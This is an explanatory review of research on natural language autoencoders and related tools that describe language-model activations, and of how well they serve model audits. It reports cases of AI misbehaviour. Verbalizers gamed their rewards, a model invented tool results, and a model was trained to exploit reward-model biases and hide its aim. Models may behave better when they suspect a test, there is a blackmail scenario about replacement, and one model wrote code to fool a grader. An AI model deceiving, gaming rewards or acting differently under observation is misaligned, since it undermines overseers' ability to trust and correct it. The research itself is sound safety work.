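
An independent reconstructor exposed these codes even when Dingeto trained it on differently worded descriptions, so they weren't simply a shared habit of phrasing.

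### Training the model that supplies the activations

Dingeto first tried several remedies that didn't work. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims raised the reward, but a separate audit found no more grounded claims than before. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units counted for the reward. Choosing the most truthful of five descriptions lowered the rate of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%. Training the target model to make its activations resemble their reconstructions removed the details from the activations.

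RECAP instead trains the target model to keep chosen facts easy to read. During training, simple classifiers called heads try to identify these facts from an activation, and their errors count towards the model's loss:

total loss = language loss + w × head loss

The weight w sets how much the heads matter. The heads read the activation directly, with no text in between, so a private code can't form between them and the model. Dingeto measured success with newly trained probes to avoid relying on the heads' own results.

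In the artificial systems, the probes identified the chosen facts perfectly, and the language loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New NLAs described those facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any RECAP run.

On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, RECAP improved the descriptions only partially. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model to keep a record of which of them had appeared recently. A verbalizer's claims that one of these words was present were correct 44% of the time with RECAP and 6% without. The language loss rose by about 0.010 nats, which wasn't distinguishable from zero.

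The probes identified the words more reliably than the verbalizer did. They ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. An auditor can therefore use the verbalizer to propose claims about the chosen words and a probe to check them.

Dingeto also simulated tampering with a description by replacing a true word with the false word that least harmed the reconstruction score. This avoided about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would have caused, so the score offered almost no protection against tampering. The RECAP probe still separated true from false words with an AUROC of 0.952, while the probe for the ordinary model fell to 0.508, about the same as guessing.

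The protection covers only facts that the developer chose in advance. For other words, the RECAP probe did no better than the ordinary one. The protection also faded within a few hundred steps of further training without the heads, although using them at every tenth step preserved most of it. A fact that is easy to read from an activation may have little influence on what the model does, so RECAP can confirm that an activation stores a fact but can't show that the model uses it.

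### Rewarding true claims

Another approach is to reward the verbalizer directly for accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this on NLAs for Qwen3-8B. To see whether the changes would help an auditor, they also developed three kinds of test:

- **Latent knowledge:** a judge uses the descriptions to infer a blogger's age group, the period in which someone wrote a book, or an essay writer's native language.
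- **Hint influence:** a judge decides whether a misleading mark beside one option caused Qwen's wrong answer. The researchers remove the mark to find out whether it did.
- **Fabrication:** Qwen has to look something up with a broken tool, and invents the result without admitting it. A judge looks for signs of this in the descriptions, such as the phrase "mock license records".

The latent-knowledge test shows that descriptions can contain information that is hard to get by asking the model. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen about each attribute using 32 wordings. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the original text.

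To reward accuracy, they had Claude Opus 4.8 read the text and four possible continuations, then score each description s from 1 to 9. They added this term to the reconstruction reward:

0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

A score of 9 added 0.0213 to the reward, a score of 5 added nothing, and a score of 1 subtracted 0.0213, so accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, 50 rounds with the added term substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. The only meaningful loss was that the NLA became worse at detecting concepts the researchers had inserted into Qwen's activations. Opus also judged the final accuracy, so the verbalizer may partly have learned which claims Opus accepts.

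When Bazzani and Mossing used an accuracy reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One text announced an event where the winner would receive Cornell gift cards and the university's Korean Language Program would honour students. The standard NLA's description wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA with the longer accuracy training described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university. Its description avoided the false names but gave less information.

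Accuracy alone can't distinguish better descriptions from more cautious ones. The description with an assertion risk of 75% could reach 0% by dropping its six unsupported or contradicted claims, without adding any information. In the 50-round version, Opus was instructed to give almost no credit for vague statements, and its vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

Longer ordinary training also made the NLAs worse at some tasks. Across 12 runs, every ability that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period, even as reconstruction kept improving. They also became less likely to name a plausible method when Qwen answered a mathematics problem without writing out its steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information may do little for reconstruction, so the verbalizer replaces it with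 information that helps more.

The NLAs, however, kept improving at revealing a secret word that a version of Qwen had learned to withhold. Results for hint influence and the blogger's age stayed flat after the first 100 rounds, perhaps because the activations contain little of that information. The best time to stop training therefore depends on what an auditor wants to find.

### Claims about the model's thinking

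The confabulation rates in these studies cover only claims that a judge can check against the text. Lek and colleagues' judge marks claims about hidden computation as "not assessed" and leaves them out of the assertion risk. If the description with eight claims also contained four about what the model was planning, its assertion risk would still be 75%, whether or not those four were true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise note that their results on themes and repetition apply only to claims about the text.

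Bazzani and Mossing's accuracy reward has the same gap. Under Opus's instructions, claims about the model's inner state don't affect the score, while false claims about the text lower it. A verbalizer could therefore improve its score by replacing claims about the text that might be false with claims about the model's intentions that nobody can check.

Anthropic acknowledges that descriptions may also be wrong about the model's internal reasoning, where mistakes are harder to catch. These mistakes could be less common than mistakes about the text, because an activation may still contain what the model is about to do even when it no longer contains a name from earlier in the passage and the verbalizer has to guess it. They could also be more common, because the verbalizer learned to guess at a model's thoughts during the warm start, and no later step corrects those guesses.

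In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will treat descriptions as testimony about a model's thoughts, and treat the absence of some matter from them as proof of innocence. Three wrong names for one singer are a good reason not to do this, but a regulator can't use them to estimate how often the claims about a model's thoughts are wrong.

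## Whether activation descriptions reveal beliefs and causes

Researchers can't check a claim about a model's thinking against the text the model was reading, but they can sometimes find evidence for it elsewhere. In one case at Anthropic, the evidence was in the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In an example from the model's system card (Anthropic's report on its testing before release), someone wrote in English at 3 a.m. that they were drinking vodka in despair while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

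The descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian before the model reached "vodka", the word that seems the obvious trigger for its Russian answer. At "sitting", for example, the description was of a message in broken English, probably translated from Russian. A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active before "vodka". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

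In each of five conversations where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the switch and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The verbalizer therefore wasn't just naming languages at random.

Nothing in the prompts justified such persistent guesses, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They later found the half-translated examples mentioned earlier, with prompts in English and answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could learn to look for signs of a user's native language and answer in it.

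The activation descriptions may not have been necessary for this discovery. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the language switching to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for the five most likely explanations. Claude Opus 4.1 named the translation error among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The researchers knew the cause when they wrote the prompt, which may have influenced their wording. An auditor with five guesses also has to decide which to investigate, and the early mentions of Russian were a reason to start with the translation error.

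### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

No records could confirm what a model believes. Developers still want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, because it might behave better in a test than in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

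To measure such suspicions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate descriptions at 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in a transcript. A language model grades the descriptions, and the transcript counts as "aware" if at least one refers to a test. For example, the grader counts "a complex GPQA-style question", which names a science benchmark, but not "Indian chemistry exam format".

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. The grader therefore interprets descriptions much as people do, but this agreement is not evidence that the descriptions are right about the model.

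Even rare grading errors could matter, because a single flagged description is enough. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions at random, the share of transcripts with at least one false flag would be:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Results from real use suggest that false flags are much rarer there. The method flagged 2 of 50 internal conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor, which corresponds to false flags on about 0.08% of descriptions. Anthropic reports that the method flagged less than 1% of transcripts of ordinary conversations with Claude.

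### Three ways to change the model's suspicion

Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction.

They first compared real use with 16 evaluations, seven of safety and nine of ability. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of them, and on seven of those Claude never mentioned a test in writing. The measure was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The noise floor comes from only 50 transcripts, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.5% to 14%. A result just above 5% could therefore be noise, but 26% is clearly higher.

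The blackmail evaluation was the only one in which Claude wrote about a suspected test in more than 5% of transcripts. There, the method detected less awareness than Claude had expressed in writing. Sampling explains part of the gap. If a remark about a test takes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 61% of the time. But even the tokens next to Claude's written suspicions produced descriptions that didn't mention a test. This failure is worrying because those written suspicions are the closest thing to ground truth in these experiments.

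The researchers also used steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations. They recorded Claude's activations on two matching prompts, only one of which included a statement that Claude was being tested, and took the difference. Adding this difference raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure, even where Claude never mentioned a test. This support is weaker than it seems, because the activations passed to the verbalizer may already have contained the added numbers, in which case the verbalizer may only have been detecting what the researchers had put there.

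Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a formal multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure can detect unspoken suspicion, but they recommend using it only for comparisons. A score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. Counting a transcript as showing awareness after one mention in 50 was also arbitrary.

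A simpler method would be to ask Claude afterwards whether the conversation was an evaluation. The researchers prefer activation descriptions because the question could prompt Claude to work out something it hadn't considered earlier, and because a deceptive model might lie.

### Belief or recognition of an artificial prompt

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between evaluations and real use. But they argue that none of these experiments shows that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that registered artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formats would differ in the same way.

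Some details of the measurements support these objections. A model could recognise a "GPQA-style question" without concluding that anyone is testing it. The two flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing evaluations, so the method may respond to testing as a topic rather than to a belief about being tested. The objection is weaker for the steering experiment, where the paired prompts differed in a statement about testing, not in format. But those activations could still represent the topic without representing a belief.

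An experiment could separate these readings by varying how artificial a prompt looks independently of the evidence that it is a test. In one conversation, a student could paste in a multiple-choice question after a long discussion of homework, which would look artificial but come from real use. In another, a test could look natural because Claude is handling an ordinary customer complaint, but Claude could find a file that already contains the customer's next reply. The file would suggest that someone had scripted the conversation, but it wouldn't mention testing, so the verbalizer would have no such mention to repeat.

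| Prompt | Expected if the state is a belief about a test | Expected if the state registers artificial appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial-looking, with strong evidence of real use | Few mentions of a test | Many mentions |
| Natural-looking, with strong evidence of a test | Many mentions of a test | Few mentions |

The researchers would also have to confirm that Claude could interpret the clue, for instance by asking about it in a separate run. Otherwise, a lack of mentions might only mean that Claude had missed the clue.

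Another approach is to edit a description and then check the model's behaviour, as in the rhyme experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did the same for a different supposed belief. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did mention it.

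The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions at one token and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added random numbers to the activation instead. The rhyme edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, but this edit changed the description of the reward, not the number to give.

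Šekrst and Geld accept that the state was connected to Claude's choice, but they don't think the experiment shows it was a belief. The state could instead have been a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer. The behaviour was also fragile, as it changed with the size of the reward and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

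### Predicting which changes to a prompt matter

Researchers can check the answers to some other questions about a model, such as which part of a prompt caused an odd response. Karvonen and colleagues developed CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find such causes.

In one example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number by the first value, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma got the range wrong by treating "max" as the upper limit. When CHIVE renamed the two values "a" and "b", only 1 response in 30 contained the error. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%, so the misleading names seem to be the main cause.

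CHIVE finds and investigates such behaviour in four steps:

1. The model under study gives 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting that behaviour in a response.
3. Claude then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to test possible causes. For each edit, the model gives another 30 responses, and a separate classifier counts how many show the behaviour.
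4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits, but don't treat the resulting explanations as ground truth. From each investigation, they take up to two edits that changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and up to two that changed it by no more than 15. The edits that had little effect are also plausible, because Claude selected them for testing.

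With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. A 50-point change is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, while a 15-point change easily could be.

A predictor then reads the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 points. This is a test of simulatability, but the possible aids are tools that read activations instead of explanations the model wrote. Some predictors have no tool, while the others can use one of these up to five times:

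- An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural language autoencoder, which describes the activations at up to 32 tokens per use.
- A sparse autoencoder, which lists the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with their labels.

An auditor can ask an activation oracle a specific question, but the question may suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10%. They consider an unprompted mention of Russian stronger evidence than a "yes" from an oracle asked whether the user is Russian. The tools' names can be confusing because the Opus 4.6 system card attributes the Russian descriptions to an "activation oracle", while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the same case as NLA work.

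### No benefit over reading the conversation

The table gives each predictor's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

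None of the tools did better than just reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini do considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for a version of Qwen that reasoned in writing before answering. It also held when Karvonen and colleagues changed the number of tool uses or tokens, and when they included the less clear-cut claims they had filtered out. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool but found none. On short conversations, even giving the predictor an NLA description of every token didn't help.

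The tools did change the predictors' answers. The NLA changed Opus's prediction on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't, and more than 80% of these changes were towards "no effect". As a result, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the others, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

One reason for this shift is that predictors can treat a cause's absence from a description as evidence that there is no cause. Asked to write an introduction for a story headlined "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", Gemma invented a tale of secret charity. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity from the story. But the description of the activation at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, and the predictor lowered its probability that the replacement would matter from 0.34 to 0.20.

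A description can also offer a plausible but false reason. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting removed the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions suggested instead that Gemma was listing famous streamers, and xQc is one. Based on this explanation, the predictor lowered the probability it gave to the right answer from 0.56 to 0.32.

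Descriptions sometimes helped predict Gemma's behavior. In one case, a predictor first assumed that the surrounding lines had caused Gemma to misread a piece of code. But the descriptions repeatedly included a general, mistaken association with that code, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake without those lines.

### Why causes may be missing from activations

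In most cases, the tools' output included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but didn't connect them. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 edits that mattered and found an explicit statement of the cause in the NLA descriptions for only three (0.6%). Extending the search to the descriptions of every token in those conversations raised the share only to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. But adding these clues to predictions made from the conversation alone raised AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what a reader could already infer.

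Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit in their hint-influence test. They built an NLA that also received activations from other layers and earlier tokens, and it did better on most of their tests but not on this one. Like Karvonen and colleagues, they suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

The loan example with factors A, B and C shows why this could be so. An activation is like a record of one applicant's factors and score. The record shows that A and B are present and that the score is 0.9, but not that removing A alone would leave the score unchanged. The effect of removing A depends on the formula, which corresponds to the weights in a network. Karvonen and colleagues also consider it possible that activations contain this information and that better tools could extract it.

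The researchers also tested whether models have special access to their own internal states by training them to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The training helped considerably, and the models came close to Opus 4.8. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, Qwen predicted its own behaviour no better than Llama did. Llama likewise did no better than Qwen when both were trained on claims about Llama. Any special access the models had gave them no detectable advantage.

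### The case for using the tools anyway

In a summary on Anthropic's research blog, Karvonen and colleagues warn against concluding that the tools are useless. CHIVE has ground truth because anyone can edit the prompt and observe the effect, but auditors need these tools most when they can't run such an experiment. The behaviour described in system cards, such as writing code to fool a grader, also tends to be more sophisticated, and it may have clearer internal representations than a mistake about a function.

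System cards often make claims about beliefs instead of causes, for instance that a model viewed bypassing a permission as legitimate. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as "suggestive evidence" until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most system-card cases don't compare the tool with a reader who had only the transcript, so it is often unclear how much the tool contributed.

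Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, comments on the results in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the study. He considers CHIVE a fair test and lowered his estimate of the tools' usefulness, but expects them to be most valuable for questions that researchers can't answer from behaviour alone. For example, it would be hard to build a convincing test in which a model had the chance to kill someone. A model's activations might also show that it recognised flaws in its answers that were too subtle for people to notice.

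Marks notes that a tool could still have helped in one CHIVE example by revealing that Qwen3-8B gave unusual weight to the first position in a list. Asked to choose two programmes from a list of 14, Qwen picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first on the list, in all 30 responses and cited the show's popularity in its chain of thought. When CHIVE moved the show to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Across the whole test, however, noise and misleading suggestions offset such clues.

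### An audit in which descriptions helped

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a better result from NLAs when they audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its hidden aim was to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Researchers first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason.

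An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model and investigated it with various tools. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models. Finding individual habits, such as adding chocolate, was not enough.

| Training data available to the agent | Effect of the NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Success in 12–15% of runs, compared with less than 3% without an NLA |
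| All of it | Higher success rate |
| Only the early data, including the invented documents | No benefit, because searching the data worked well |

In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

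The NLA was not trained on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore believe that the NLA's training drew out knowledge already in the model.

They also knew which layer to examine, because earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network. They trained the NLA on that layer. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and could wrongly conclude from the later layer that the habits had no common aim.

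The success rate is low in absolute terms. If each run succeeds 13% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten independent runs is:

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

The auditor would still have to recognise the right report among several wrong ones. In this experiment, the researchers could do so because they knew the hidden aim.

### How both results can hold

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to what an auditor has to find. Training a model to have a hidden aim can leave traces in its activations that are unrelated to the current prompt. An auditor who asks for an omelette recipe and finds a reference to reward models in the activation description has an obvious lead. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the conversation, as "max" and "min" were, and the predictor has to work out which of many visible details it is.

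Models trained to keep a secret word show the same pattern. An auditor can often identify the word by looking for concepts that are active in the network but absent from the prompt. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the secret-keeping version's and had an NLA describe the differences. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested.

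The language-switching case also fits, even though nobody had planted the fault. The early mentions of Russian stood out because the prompt contained none. In the blackmail evaluation, a reference to a safety test stands out in the same way if the prompt doesn't mention one. But a description alone is weak evidence about whether Claude declined to blackmail Kyle because it suspected a test, which is a causal question like those in CHIVE.

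Anthropic suppressed representations related to being in a test while Claude Opus 4.6 went through safety evaluations. Claude became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and assist with misuse, while most other results changed little. Claude may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also offers a less troubling explanation. Considering whether a request is a test may be part of how Claude recognises misuse. If so, Claude would also do this in real use, and the experiment removed a safeguard that would normally be present there.
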